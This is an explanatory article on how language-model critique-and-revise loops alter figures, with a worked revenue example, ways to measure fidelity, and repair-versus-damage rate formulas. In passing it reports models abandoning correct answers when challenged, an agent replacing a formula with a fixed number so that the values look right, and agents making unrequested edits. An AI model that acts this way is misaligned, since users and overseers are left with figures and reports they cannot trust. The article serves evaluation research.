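# Data Fidelity When Language Models Critique and Revise Their Own Output

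## Critique-and-revise loops and the meaning of data fidelity

In a critique-and-revise loop, a language model (a program that writes text in reply to a written instruction, or prompt) produces a draft, a critic lists the draft's faults, and a reviser rewrites the draft in response. The critic and reviser are usually language models too, and often they are the same model that wrote the draft, given different prompts. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives the usual rationale that recognising an error should be easier than avoiding it.

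Much of the text that passes through these loops reports figures. Data fidelity is how closely such text agrees with its source data, meaning the table, document or calculation it should report. A revision can be easier to read than the draft but report the data less accurately.

### The steps of the loop

Self-Refine, a method that Madaan and colleagues published in 2023, is the historical model. It uses one language model and no additional training. With M for the model, x for the task and t for the round, the steps are:

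1. Draft: y₀ = M(drafting prompt, x)
2. Critique: fₜ = M(critique prompt, x, yₜ)
3. Revision: yₜ₊₁ = M(revision prompt, x, yₜ, fₜ)

Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of rounds or until the critique contains a signal that the draft needs no more work. Madaan and colleagues reported gains of 5 to 40 percentage points over single-pass output from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, however, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) traced one of those gains to a weak prompt for the first draft.

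A small business example shows one round. The source data are a company's revenue and its operating margin (operating profit as a share of revenue):

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $41.8m | $46.2m |
| Operating margin | 12.4% | 11.9% |

The draft reads: "Revenue rose 10.5% to $46.2 million in 2025, while operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points to 11.9%." The critic calls the sentence too dense. The revision reads: "Revenue grew more than 10% to about $46 million, while margin fell 0.5%." The critique concerned only style, but the revision changed almost every quantity in the sentence.

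Developers have varied each step, the critique most of all. Some loops leave it out, an approach Kamoi and colleagues call direct refinement. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used direct refinement for logic puzzles and word games but kept a written critique for more complex reasoning questions. The method in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), which targets industrial uses, requires the critic to identify exactly three flaws in every draft, because a critic that may name none can return an empty approval. As a result, a draft with fewer than three flaws still receives three complaints, and the reviser must address them all.

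*Spark-to-Paper* (2026), a system that writes research papers, instead requires the critic to support each complaint by quoting the passage it challenges. The system then checks whether the problem exists, whether the manuscript already addresses it elsewhere, and whether it falls outside the stated scope of the work. Only complaints that pass these checks lead to revisions.

Stopping rules differ as well. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline that generates test questions for business software, revises a draft only if it fails a deterministic validator (ordinary code that returns pass or fail), whatever the critique contains. A cap on the number of rounds ends the loop for drafts that keep failing. A validator that compared figures with the table would have passed the revenue draft and left it just as dense, which may suit a financial report but not a press release.

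### What the critic knows

Self-critique, in the strict sense, is critique by the same model that wrote the draft, without new outside information. Huang and colleagues named the whole critique-and-revise procedure intrinsic self-correction, and Stav and colleagues use the same term. Whether the procedure raises accuracy depends on the task.

A second model can act as the critic, but researchers disagree on how to classify its feedback. Huang and colleagues count another model's comments as external feedback. Kamoi and colleagues consider separately whether the same model writes and criticises, and where the feedback gets its information. Their scheme suits figures better, because a second model that sees only the revenue draft may flag an odd phrase or an implausible growth rate, but has no data to determine whether 2025 revenue was $46.2 million or $42.6 million.

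Separating the critic from the generator by prompt alone is weaker still. The *WinSyn* pipeline gives them different prompt templates and, where possible, separate model calls to reduce the risk that a model endorses its own output. A separate call to the same model remains self-critique under the definition above.

A critique-and-revise loop gains outside information when the critic receives something the writer did not have, such as a program's output, a search result or a human comment. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, found that correction with external resources was steadier than intrinsic correction, which uses none.

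The source table is a borderline case. If the writer and critic both have it, the critic has no information that the writer lacked, so the procedure is still self-critique, though the critic can check each figure against the table. If the critic receives only the draft, it has less information than the writer had. Descriptions of a loop often name the models but give little detail about their inputs, so readers have to check what each prompt contains to judge the loop's effect on figures.

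### Where the loops are in use

*MaRGen* (Koshkin, Dai and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example from data analysis of a critic that has less information than the writer. It describes a system that queries a database of Amazon orders and writes market reports from the results. Claude 3.5 Sonnet plays every role. As Researcher, it runs four to eight database queries. As Writer, it receives the full history of queries and results and produces a report with charts. As Reviewer, it receives each page as a 600 by 600 pixel image, along with the earlier reviews and the Writer's replies, and scores the report from 1 to 10 on clarity and on layout. The loop ends when both scores reach 10 or after four rounds.

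The query results never reach the Reviewer. A report with a wrong revenue figure can therefore earn two perfect scores and end the loop.

Koshkin and colleagues have good evidence that revision improved the reports on the qualities they scored. Across 20 reports, average scores started at around 7 for clarity and 8 for layout and then rose, and the model preferred later versions even when it was not told which round each came from. The loop probably also made the reports more complete, since first drafts tended to omit important findings and the Writer could usually add text on request. As for whether the data are correct, Koshkin and colleagues point out that users can inspect every query, and they describe a preliminary trial of a separate Verifier.

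Developers also use loops to make training data. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic did this to make a model less harmful. The researchers collected 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. A model wrote an answer to each prompt. In each of four rounds, it criticised its latest answer against a principle drawn at random from a list of 16 and rewrote it. The researchers then trained a new model on the revisions from every round, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

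Harmlessness scores rose with each revision, while scores that measured only helpfulness fell. Bai and colleagues read samples and found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, even though the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. They did not measure whether the revisions changed dates or quantities, and any altered figure would have gone into the training data.

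*R2-Write* (2026) applies a related idea to training writing models. A model receives an article and an evaluation of it, and must present the evaluator's points as the author's own discoveries, giving the exact original wording and replacement for each change. The finished example looks like self-critique, although the feedback came from the evaluator. The paired wording also helps data fidelity, because anyone can search the pairs for numbers that differ.

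### The parts of data fidelity

A faithful text agrees with its source data in six respects. In the revenue example they are:

- **Value:** the number itself, 46.2 and not 42.6.
- **Unit:** millions of dollars, or percentage points as against percent.
- **Referent:** the thing the number describes, here this company's revenue or its operating margin.
- **Period:** the date or span of time, here 2025 compared with 2024.
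- **Qualification:** any wording that limits the figure, such as "about", "preliminary" or "excluding acquisitions".
- **Completeness:** the presence of every figure that the text is required to give.

XBRL, a standard format for computer-readable accounts, has a similar scheme for business reporting. Open Risk Manual's *XBRL Fact* defines a fact as a value for a business concept that belongs to a given entity and period and has a given unit, so a number alone is not a fact. XBRL International's *Open Information Model 1.0* also lists concept, entity and period as core dimensions. A program can detect when one of these is missing from a database because each has its own field. In prose they are ordinary words, and a reviser may cut them to shorten a sentence.

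Checking only the numbers would miss many errors. In *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, Thomson and Reiter (2020) had three annotators mark the errors in 21 basketball reports that neural systems had written from game statistics. They found 418 errors, about 20 per report, and more than half were not in the numbers. There were 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names (a category that included days of the week) and 80 wrong words, such as "out-scored" for a team that had scored less. The systems were much weaker than current models and wrote in a single pass, so the spread across categories is more useful than the total, which is a poor guide to revision today.

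The parts also overlap. Thomson and Reiter describe a sentence that credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds. Williams had 14 and 1, and another player, Solomon Hill, had 30 and 6. An annotator could mark two wrong values or one wrong referent. Thomson and Reiter told annotators to choose the reading with the fewest mistakes, and any count of errors depends on conventions like this.

### Truth, good writing and the previous draft

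Data fidelity is narrower than truth. If someone had mistyped the 2025 revenue in the table, and the real figure was $42.6 million, the draft would match the table but still be false. A claim can also be true without being supported by the data. One of Thomson and Reiter's examples is a report that names a team's next opponent, and may be right by luck, when the system had no data on the next game.

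Thomson and Reiter mark only statements that are false in the real world, so they would not count a lucky guess as an error. They think this is what users want, and they acknowledge that others take a different view. For a critique-and-revise loop, the stricter standard of agreement with the source data has a practical advantage, because someone can check every figure against a known document. Under this standard, a reviser that detects a possible mistake in the table should report it and leave the figure unchanged, since a silent correction makes the text disagree with its source and hides the problem from whoever maintains the table.

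Data fidelity is also separate from good writing, as the *MaRGen* scores for clarity and layout illustrate, and from agreement with the previous draft. If the draft had given revenue growth as 15.0% instead of the correct 10.5%, a revision that kept the number would have matched the draft and still been wrong. Comparing two versions shows where the text changed, but determining which version is correct requires checking them against the source data.

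### The revenue example, change by change

The draft passes on all six counts. Eurostat's glossary entry *Percentage change* (2021) defines growth as the later number divided by the earlier one, minus 1, times 100. Here that is (46.2 ÷ 41.8 − 1) × 100, or 10.5%. The draft does not state the 2024 figures, but a reader can recover them, since 46.2 ÷ 1.105 gives 41.8 and 11.9 plus 0.5 gives 12.4.

The revision makes six changes:

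| Draft | Revision | Part affected | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5% | more than 10% | Value | Harmless rounding |
| $46.2 million | about $46 million | Value | Harmless rounding |
| in 2025 | (absent) | Period | Dropped year |
| to 11.9% | (absent) | Completeness | Dropped level |
| 0.5 percentage points | 0.5% | Unit | Unit error |
| operating margin | margin | Referent | Loosened referent |

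The rounding is harmless for a general reader, because both statements are true and "about" marks the second as approximate. An analyst might object, because readers of the revision can no longer work out the 2024 revenue and can tell only that it was below roughly $42.3 million. How much rounding is acceptable depends on the text's purpose, and it is best to set the tolerance before revision begins.

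Whether omitting the year and writing only "margin" loses information depends on the context. Under a heading such as "Operating results, 2025", a reader would infer the year and the type of margin. If someone copies the sentence into an email without the heading, the reader can't tell which period the growth rate covers or whether the margin is gross, operating or net.

The unit is wrong in any setting. Eurostat's beginners' guide, *Percentage change and percentage points* (2021), reserves percentage points for differences between rates, and a margin is a rate. A 0.5% fall from 12.4% gives 12.4 × 0.995, or 12.34%. The margin fell to 11.9%, a relative fall of about 4%, eight times what the revision states. The Journalist's Resource's *Percent Change Versus Percentage-Point Change* (2022) warns reporters that many people confuse the two measures, so some readers will guess the intended meaning.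 Others will not, and the revision also dropped "to 11.9%", which would have let anyone with the previous year's report notice that a 0.5% fall from 12.4% does not give 11.9%.

The critic's complaint was reasonable, and the reviser could have addressed it without changing any figures: "Revenue rose 10.5% in 2025, to $46.2 million. Operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points, to 11.9%."

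## Measuring whether a revision kept the data

A person can check one revised sentence against a table of four numbers by eye, but a company that revises thousands of reports needs an automatic measure. The available measures give different results even for a sentence as short as the revenue example. Some compare the revision with the draft, and others with the source data.

### Matching numerals

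The simplest measure is the number of numerals in the draft that reappear in the revision. The revenue draft contains five: 10.5, 46.2, 2025, 0.5 and 11.9. The revision contains 10, 46 and 0.5, so it scores 1 out of 5. The one match, 0.5, is now wrong because the revision changed 0.5 percentage points to 0.5%. Numeral matching therefore counts two harmless roundings as losses and the unit error as a success.

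Small differences in the matching rule change the score. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) treated a trailing percent sign as part of the numeral. Under that rule, the draft's "0.5" does not match the revision's "0.5%", and the score falls to 0 out of 5. The rule catches the unit error, but partly by luck, since it would also count "10.5%" as lost if a reviser wrote "10.5 percent".

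Nakajima and Mizuno applied the rule to 91,953 rewrites of scientific abstracts by 23 model versions. Each model condensed an abstract into bullet points and then expanded them into a new abstract, with no critique in between. The average share of numerals retained ranged from 0.748 for Llama 4 Maverick to 0.904 for Muse-Glimmer. But about a third of the abstracts had no numerals and automatically scored 1, and excluding them lowers the range to roughly 0.63 to 0.86.

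Matching numbers by value avoids counting some preserved data as lost. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) built a checker for "humanizers", tools that rewrite AI-generated text so that detectors classify it as human-written. The checker treats $1.9 billion and 1,900 million as the same number, but it counts rounding and all unit conversions as changes, even exact conversions such as "two decades" to "twenty years". A second AI system audited 20 pairs of texts and agreed with 26 of the checker's 31 flags. Two of the five disputed flags were exact unit conversions. The audit also found two altered items that the checker had not extracted. No human annotators took part, so these error rates are rough.

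No form of numeral matching checks what a number describes. The sentence "Revenue rose 11.9% to $46.2 million in 2025, while operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points to 10.5%" has two figures swapped but still scores 5 out of 5. So does a version in which revenue fell by 10.5%. Matching also misses figures that the reviser invents, unless it is run in reverse to find new numerals in the revision.

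Lost qualifications are invisible too. Nakajima and Mizuno had two people compare 80 of the rewritten abstracts with the originals. The readers found one that had dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase and another that had narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians".

Numeral matching is still useful for flagging possible data loss, because it takes little compute and shows an editor where each missing numeral was. Embedding similarity is less useful. It converts each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measures how close the two lists are. In the abstracts study, the average similarity was between 0.90 and 0.95 for every model, including the one that kept the fewest numerals, while unrelated abstracts averaged 0.11. A high score shows that two texts cover the same subject, but as Wang and colleagues point out, changing a number can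 have almost no effect on the score.

### Comparing claims

A claim-level comparison splits the draft into statements that can each be true or false, finds each one in the revision, and checks it against the source data. The revenue draft makes four claims:

| Claim in the draft | What the revision has | Verdict against the source data |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue grew 10.5% in 2025 | Grew more than 10%, no year | Correct but less precise; period missing |
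| Revenue was $46.2 million in 2025 | About $46 million, no year | Correct but less precise; period missing |
| Operating margin fell 0.5 percentage points in 2025 | "Margin" fell 0.5%, no year | Wrong unit |
| Operating margin was 11.9% in 2025 | Nothing | Missing |

If a heading supplies the year and the rounding is within tolerance, the revision keeps two of the four claims, gets one wrong and omits one. If the sentence has to stand alone, the revenue claims also fail because the year is missing, and the score is 0 out of 4. Under both rules, the comparison correctly marks the margin claim as an error, whereas matching bare digits counted it as correct.

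The method is harder to automate because a reviser rewords things. In *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a study of AI code review, Kwon (2026) tried to trace 146 findings from a first round of review into a second. A strict matching rule found 91.1% of them and a looser rule found 96.6%. A manual check showed that most of the findings that seemed missing had only been retitled.

Developers often have a language model do the splitting and matching, so the model's weakness with numbers can affect the result. *NumPert* (2025) altered the numbers in claims paired with evidence, and leading models became much less accurate at judging whether the evidence supported the claim. Prompts that took account of such alterations recovered part of the lost accuracy. Models have improved since then, so the size of the drop is probably out of date. It is still safer to have the model locate the claim and ordinary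 code compare its number with the table.

### Checking fields and protected content

A spreadsheet or slide deck stores many of its figures in fields that a program can read directly, so a checker can find 2025 revenue without interpreting a sentence. It can also compare everything outside the requested edit with the original file. Two benchmarks from 2026 do this. Both test AI agents (language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps) on edits that a user requests, without a critic. They are relevant to critique-and-revise loops because a critique, like a user's request, limits what should change. For example, the complaint that the revenue sentence was too dense gave the reviser no reason to alter a figure.

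*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents on 210 tasks involving Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. Each task has its own deterministic program that checks the file's internal structure, looks for required keywords in the new text, and confirms that specified content outside the edit is intact. In one spreadsheet task, the program confirms that two cells hold formulas instead of typed-in numbers, then recalculates the totals the formulas should give. The best combination of model and software, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, passed 67.1% of the tasks.

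Jiang and colleagues also tested the checks themselves. They took 36 outputs that both a human auditor and the checks had accepted, and damaged each in five ways:

| Type of damage | Caught |
|---|---|
| Error in the requested content | 35 of 36 |
| Damage to the file's native structure | 33 of 36 |
| Change to protected content | 34 of 36 |
| Deleted output file | 36 of 36 |
| Unreadable output file | 36 of 36 |
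| All 180 mutations | 174 of 180 |

The overall rate is 96.7%, but that includes deleted and unreadable files, which are easy to detect. Excluding them gives 102 of 108, or 94.4%, a better guide to how the checks handle files that look normal.

A second test compared the checks with a human auditor's verdicts on 128 outputs. The two agreed on 122, with three false passes and three false fails. In one false pass, the agent put the slides in the right order but changed the dimensions of the whole presentation, which the checking program did not test. Preservation checks can detect changes only to the properties they were written to cover. The keyword checks have a similar weakness, since a sentence can contain the right keywords and still misstate the data.

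*The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, September 2026) introduced OfficeEditBench, which has 170 tasks. Each task lists the updates the agent must make and the content it must leave alone. In one task, the agent must correct California's electricity total for January 2024 from 20,705,477 to 20,075,477 megawatt-hours. It must update a workbook, a chart in a presentation and the conclusions drawn from them, while leaving the raw records and the figures for other states and months unchanged.

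Wu and Wu's tests of their own checks show why a single average is a poor measure. For 50 easy tasks, they prepared files with the correct edit plus one unrelated change. The checks rejected all 50, yet the files averaged 90 points out of 100 because most of the points were for the requested edit. On the hard tasks, unedited files scored 100 for preservation and 0 for the required updates. A loop that never changes anything will score very well on preservation, so reports should give both scores together.

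Wu and Wu then ran three commercial products on all 170 tasks. OpenAI's Codex made the requested change in all 50 easy tasks but passed only 42, because it also made a hidden worksheet visible in the other eight. No product passed any of the 50 hard tasks, each of which required edits across three files. Some failures would matter to anyone who relied on the document. In one, the agent changed a deadline to 30 days after acceptance but left out the condition that the invoice be compliant. In another, an agent had apparently replaced an averaging formula with a fixed number, so the displayed values were right but the result would no longer update when the source data changed.

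The strict checks also produced false alarms. They rejected a chart value of 20.075477 million, which was exactly right, because the reference answer had rounded it to 20.0755 million. Wu and Wu did not calibrate the verdicts against human judgement, so the pass rates probably understate how many files were usable.

Some experiments use related measures, such as the break rate (how often a revision spoils something that was right) or round-trip reconstruction, in which a model makes an edit and then has to undo it.

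### Scores from an LLM judge

An LLM judge is a language model that scores a text or picks the better of two. It can assess qualities that no simple program can, such as clarity. Rising judge scores are weak evidence of data fidelity, as the *MaRGen* market reports show, though many developers use them as evidence that their loop works.

The model still favored later versions when their order was hidden, which suggests that scores did not rise merely from a bias toward text presented as a revision. Koshkin and colleagues also briefly inspected reports from different rounds and found the later ones clearly better. The reports therefore probably improved as documents. But neither comparison involved checking the figures in successive versions against the query results, so a later version could have been clearer and fuller yet less accurate.

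The judge's pairwise scores for the final reports agreed fairly well with the average scores of two human reviewers, with a correlation of 0.6. This supports using the judge to estimate a human reader's opinion of quality, but neither the judge nor a human reader can check the figures without the query results.

Length could also influence which version is preferred, because hiding the order of the versions does not hide the text that the Writer added. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tested a small judge model by padding good answers with repeated sentences. The judge preferred the padded answer 7.5% of the time in English and 25% of the time in Hindi. Length alone is therefore unlikely to explain a consistent preference in English, though KC tested one model on only ten reference answers per language.

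A judge can provide better evidence if it is first tested on texts where the right verdict is known. KC produces such texts by damaging a good answer in a controlled way, such as corrupting its numbers, so the original is known to be better. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) pairs changes that should alter the verdict with changes that should not, such as paraphrasing and reformatting. To test for data fidelity, the judge would receive the source table and two versions of a sentence. Some pairs would change "percentage points" to "percent", and others would differ only in phrasing. If the judge reliably separates the two kinds, its verdicts on figures can be useful evidence.

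### The design of a controlled test

A sound experiment needs drafts that someone has verified as correct, and copies of them with deliberately planted errors. The experimenter can then check whether the loop fixes the planted errors and whether it introduces new ones into the correct drafts. Testing only faulty drafts makes a loop look better than it would be in use, where most figures may already be right. The planted errors should cover units, referents, time periods, qualifications and omissions as well as values.

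The experimenter then scores every figure separately, since one verdict per document cannot distinguish a revision that fixed three errors out of four from one that fixed none. Software research has a good model for this. Zhu, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, planted bugs in working programs and recorded the exact lines that would fix them. To score a model's fix for one bug, they placed it in a copy of the program with all the other bugs correctly repaired, and ran the tests. A failure elsewhere could not hide a successful fix. They reported two numbers, in simplified form:

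- Precision = necessary and correct line edits ÷ all line edits
- Recall = bugs fixed ÷ bugs planted

GPT-5.1-Codex reached a test score of 76.1% but a precision of only 39.7%, because it rewrote large amounts of working code despite instructions to make minimal edits. Allowing up to three more attempts raised test scores and recall for the models in the study but did not substantially improve precision. In a report, the equivalent of precision is the share of changed figures that needed changing, which is zero in the revenue example. Unnecessary rewriting is also riskier in prose than in code, because a report usually has no test suite to catch new errors.

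Control arms (groups of drafts that get a different treatment) show which part of the loop is responsible for a result:

| Arm | Treatment of the draft | What it helps to measure |
|---|---|---|
| No revision | Nobody changes it, and the scorer grades it twice | Noise in the scoring |
| Rewriting without critique | The reviser gets a general request to improve it | Damage from rewriting alone |
| Uninformative critique | The reviser gets a comment that identifies no particular fault | The effect of pressure to change something |
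| Full loop | The reviser gets the critic's actual comments | The effect of what the critique contains |

Kwon's code-review study shows how much a control can change a conclusion. Two models each listed the faults in a file, then revised their lists in a second pass after seeing each other's. They found the planted defect in 18 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 with a single pass, and Kwon first attributed the improvement to the exchange of lists. In a control arm with a second pass but no exchange, the models found the defect in 22 of 24 runs, and Kwon withdrew the explanation.

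The arms also need equal amounts of computation. A full loop calls the model at least three times, for the draft, the critique and the revision, and extra calls can improve a result whatever they contain. In the unrevised arm, the model could use the same amount of computation to write several drafts and choose one. Computation can differ greatly between setups. In *DocOps*, agents used about 31,500 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per task with one set of software and 664,900 with another.

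Noise can come from the scorer or from the writer. The twice-graded drafts measure noise from the scorer. If a judge marks 5% of figures as changed in an unchanged text, a measured damage of 5% is not evidence that a revision changed any data. Judges can be much noisier than that. When KC swapped the order of two English answers, the small judge gave the same verdict in only 63% of cases. Repeated runs measure noise from the writer. In two of Kwon's arms the stored first-round prompts were identical, yet one found the defect in 15 of 24 runs and the other in 20. Kwon did not confirm that the model version and settings were also the same.

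Finally, the scorer needs a test with known answers. Kwon took true claims about the code and made 12 of them false by moving them to the wrong place, reversing their meaning or changing a quantity. The scorer rejected all 12. It accepted 11 of 12 unaltered claims and wrongly rejected none. This result is encouraging but imprecise, because a scorer that misses up to about a quarter of false claims could plausibly reject all 12. Kwon had to discard an earlier version of this test because the labels revealed which claims were false.

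### Figures in the same document are not independent

A reviser that misreads one column heading can get ten figures wrong at once. Those ten errors are closer to one observation than to ten, and testing them as if they were independent will produce false positives. Statisticians call this clustering. A standard approximation of the effective sample size divides the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of items per document and ρ is the correlation between items in the same document. With 20 reports of 20 figures each and a correlation of 0.2, the 400 figures provide about as much information as 83 independent ones.

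Kwon's main result disappeared for this reason. Each arm had 24 runs, three on each of eight files. The blind second pass found the planted defect in 22 runs and the single pass in 14. A standard test that treats the runs as independent gives p = 0.017, which is below the usual 0.05 threshold for a publishable finding. This means that a gap at least this large would arise less than 2% of the time if the arms were equally good.

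The repeats added little information, though. Across all four arms, they were all hits or all misses in 21 of the 32 combinations of file and arm. Kwon therefore compared the arms file by file. The second pass did better on five files and tied on the other three. If the arms were equally good, each of those five files would be equally likely to favour either arm, and the chance of all five favouring the same arm would be 2/2⁵. This gives p = 0.0625, so the finding no longer passes the threshold. The p-value for a comparison with an outside tool likewise rose from 0.019 to 0.109.

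Eight files were too few to detect anything except a very large effect, so the corrected result does not show that a second pass is useless. More repeats on the same files would not have helped. Kwon calculated that a follow-up would need 12 to 25 files to have an 80% chance of detecting a moderate effect, assuming that one arm does better on 30% to 60% of files and worse on none.

The same correction applies to prose. In the humanizer study, each commercial tool changed or lost between 2 and 13 of 56 numbers, but those numbers came from at most 20 source texts. To calculate confidence intervals for comparisons across tools, Wang and colleagues resampled whole source texts, each with all its rewrites, 2,000 times. Researchers testing critique-and-revise loops can resample whole reports the same way. If the intervals are too wide, they need more reports, because extra numbers from the same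 reports add much less information.

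## Repair rate and damage rate

Scoring every figure before and after revision gives two rates. The repair rate, r, is the probability that one round of revision makes a wrong figure right. The damage rate, d, is the probability that it makes a right figure wrong. Whether revision helps depends on these two rates and on the accuracy of the draft. Most published measurements come from question answering, where the item scored is a model's answer, not a figure in a report.

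### One round of revision

Let p be the share of figures in the draft that are right. After one round, the right figures are those that were right and stayed right, plus those that were wrong and became right:

p′ = p(1 − d) + (1 − p)r

The change in accuracy is (1 − p)r − pd. A round therefore improves accuracy only if r/d is greater than p/(1 − p), the number of correct figures for each wrong one.

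Suppose a reviser repairs 20% of wrong figures (r = 0.20) and damages 2% of right ones (d = 0.02). If 950 of 1,000 figures are right, it repairs 10 of the 50 wrong figures but damages 19 of the right ones, so accuracy falls from 95% to 94.1%. If only 600 are right, it repairs 80 and damages 12, and accuracy rises from 60% to 66.8%. The difference is a base-rate effect. The reviser is ten times as likely to repair a wrong figure as to damage a right one, but the more accurate draft has 19 right figures for each wrong one.

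Reitich (2026) shows in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must be more than 3 times the damage rate to improve a draft that is 75% accurate, and more than 19 times to improve one that is 95% accurate. Since the repair rate can't exceed 1, a reviser that damages more than 1 in 19 correct figures (about 5.3%) can't improve a 95% accurate draft.

### Repeated rounds

If the rates stay the same, accuracy moves towards the level where repairs and damage cancel out. Setting pd equal to (1 − p)r gives that level:

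p* = r/(r + d)

In the example it is 0.20/0.22, or 90.9%. Subtracting p* from both sides of the update formula shows how fast accuracy approaches it:

p′ − p* = (1 − r − d)(p − p*)

Each round multiplies the gap between accuracy and p* by 1 − r − d, which is 0.78 here. After t rounds, accuracy is p* + (1 − r − d)ᵗ(p₀ − p*), where p₀ is the accuracy of the first draft.

| Rounds | Draft at 95% | Draft at 60% |
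|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% | 66.8% |
| 2 | 93.4% | 72.1% |
| 5 | 92.1% | 82.0% |
| Limit | 90.9% | 90.9% |

On average, a single round of revision makes a draft worse if it starts above the limit and better if it starts below it.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same result in different notation. Its confidence level is 1 − d, its critique score is r, and its α is 1 − r − d, so a high α means slow convergence. Other papers use α for unrelated quantities, such as agreement among human annotators in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026).

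Yang and colleagues call r/(r + d) an upper bound, which is misleading for a draft whose accuracy starts above it. In one of their own tests, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B on school maths problems fell towards r/(r + d) from above when they used the prompt "Are you sure?"

With rates estimated from a single round, the formula produced curves that closely matched five rounds of actual revision across a selection of models and datasets. When Llama 3 8B started from answer sets with accuracies between 0% and 100%, its accuracy ended at about the same level each time.

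### What the formula assumes

The limit holds only if the repair and damage rates stay constant. Yang and colleagues found that both barely changed over successive rounds for Llama 3 8B, but they simply asked the model the same question again each time. A critic that must name three flaws every round could run out of real ones, and the damage rate might then rise from round to round, which would lower the limit. Long editing sequences are a harder test of the constant-rate assumption than five rounds of question answering.

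The formula also applies the same damage rate to a figure that the reviser has just repaired as to one that was right all along. Yang and colleagues made this assumption plausible by giving the model only its latest answer. In a loop that keeps earlier critiques, a reviser might leave a repaired figure alone or restore the old error.

Reitich tested the assumption on a chain of two different steps. Mistral answered a problem again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then checked the answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Reitich multiplied the transition probabilities of the two steps and compared the product with the observed result of the whole chain. The average gap was between 0.02 and 0.06 in three samples, though it reached 0.13 in one group of problems. The correctness of the middle answer therefore summarized its history fairly well, but not for every type of problem.

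Forecasting later rounds from the first also requires the items to be alike. Suppose half the errors in a draft are typing mistakes, which the reviser repairs 40% of the time, and half are misread definitions, which it never repairs. The overall repair rate is 20% in the first round. Misread definitions make up more of the errors left for the second round, so the rate falls to 15%, and a forecast based on the first round would be too optimistic.

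Reitich found a similar problem when the mix of arithmetic problems changed. Rates pooled across all difficulty levels mispredicted accuracy by an average of 7.1 percentage points, and using separate rates for each level cut the error to 3.8 points. Rates may not transfer between models either. Li (2026), as summarised in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), found that weaker models repaired their own errors more often than stronger ones, whose remaining errors were harder to correct.

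Whether errors are independent matters when the whole report has to be right. If d = 0.01 for each figure and errors occur independently, a correct report of 40 figures stays correct through one round with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. About a third of such reports would contain at least one new error, even though 99% of the figures would still be correct.

If the figures all fail together, for example because the reviser misreads a column heading, 99% of reports stay intact and 1% gain 40 errors. The expected number of new errors is 0.4 per report, the same as when figures fail independently. Real reports probably fall between these two cases, so an experimenter should count intact reports as well as calculate the damage rate d.

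### The early evidence

In 2023, Huang and colleagues asked models to review their answers and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. These are some of their results, in percent correct:

| Model and test | First answer | After 1 round | After 2 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
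| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

The common-sense test is multiple choice, and its wrong options often seem relevant to the question. Huang and colleagues suggest that asking GPT-3.5 to review its answer pushed it towards one of them. The wording of the prompt also affected accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's score on the maths problems fell only from 91.5% to 91.0% when it was asked to verify and explain its answer.

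Totals like these don't determine the two rates. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 maths answers right at first and 183 after one round. It could have repaired anywhere from none to all of the nine wrong answers, so, as Reitich points out, it must have damaged between 8 and 17 right ones, a damage rate of 4.2% to 8.9%.

Huang and colleagues also ran a version that used the correct answer to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. GPT-4 then repaired four of its nine errors, reaching 195 out of 200. Its main difficulty without the correct answers was identifying which of its own answers to leave alone.

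The FlipFlop experiment tested how far pressure alone could damage answers. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, then challenged every answer, right or wrong, without naming a particular fault. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and accuracy fell by an average of 17 points. The drop was 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

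Every model was more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, but still lost 6.4 points. Changing a right answer always makes it wrong, so the damage rate is 10.4%. The repair rate is at most 30.3%, because a model can replace one wrong option with another.

Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research in 2024 and found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves from prompted feedback alone in general tasks. Many of the positive results came from experiments that used the correct answers to guide revision or started from needlessly weak first answers. The survey found that correction did work with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training for correction. It also found an exception for answers made up of parts that a model can check separately. A report full of figures resembles that exception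 if the critic has the source table.

### Measuring both rates

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* reports both rates for two methods with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged over three of the hardest tests in its benchmark, CorrectBench. Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers its own checking questions, repaired 40.8% of wrong answers and damaged 7.5% of right ones. RARR, which searches for evidence, repaired 47.1% and damaged 4.5%. At these rates, revision lowers overall accuracy if the initial accuracy is above about 84% for Chain-of-Verification or 91% for RARR.

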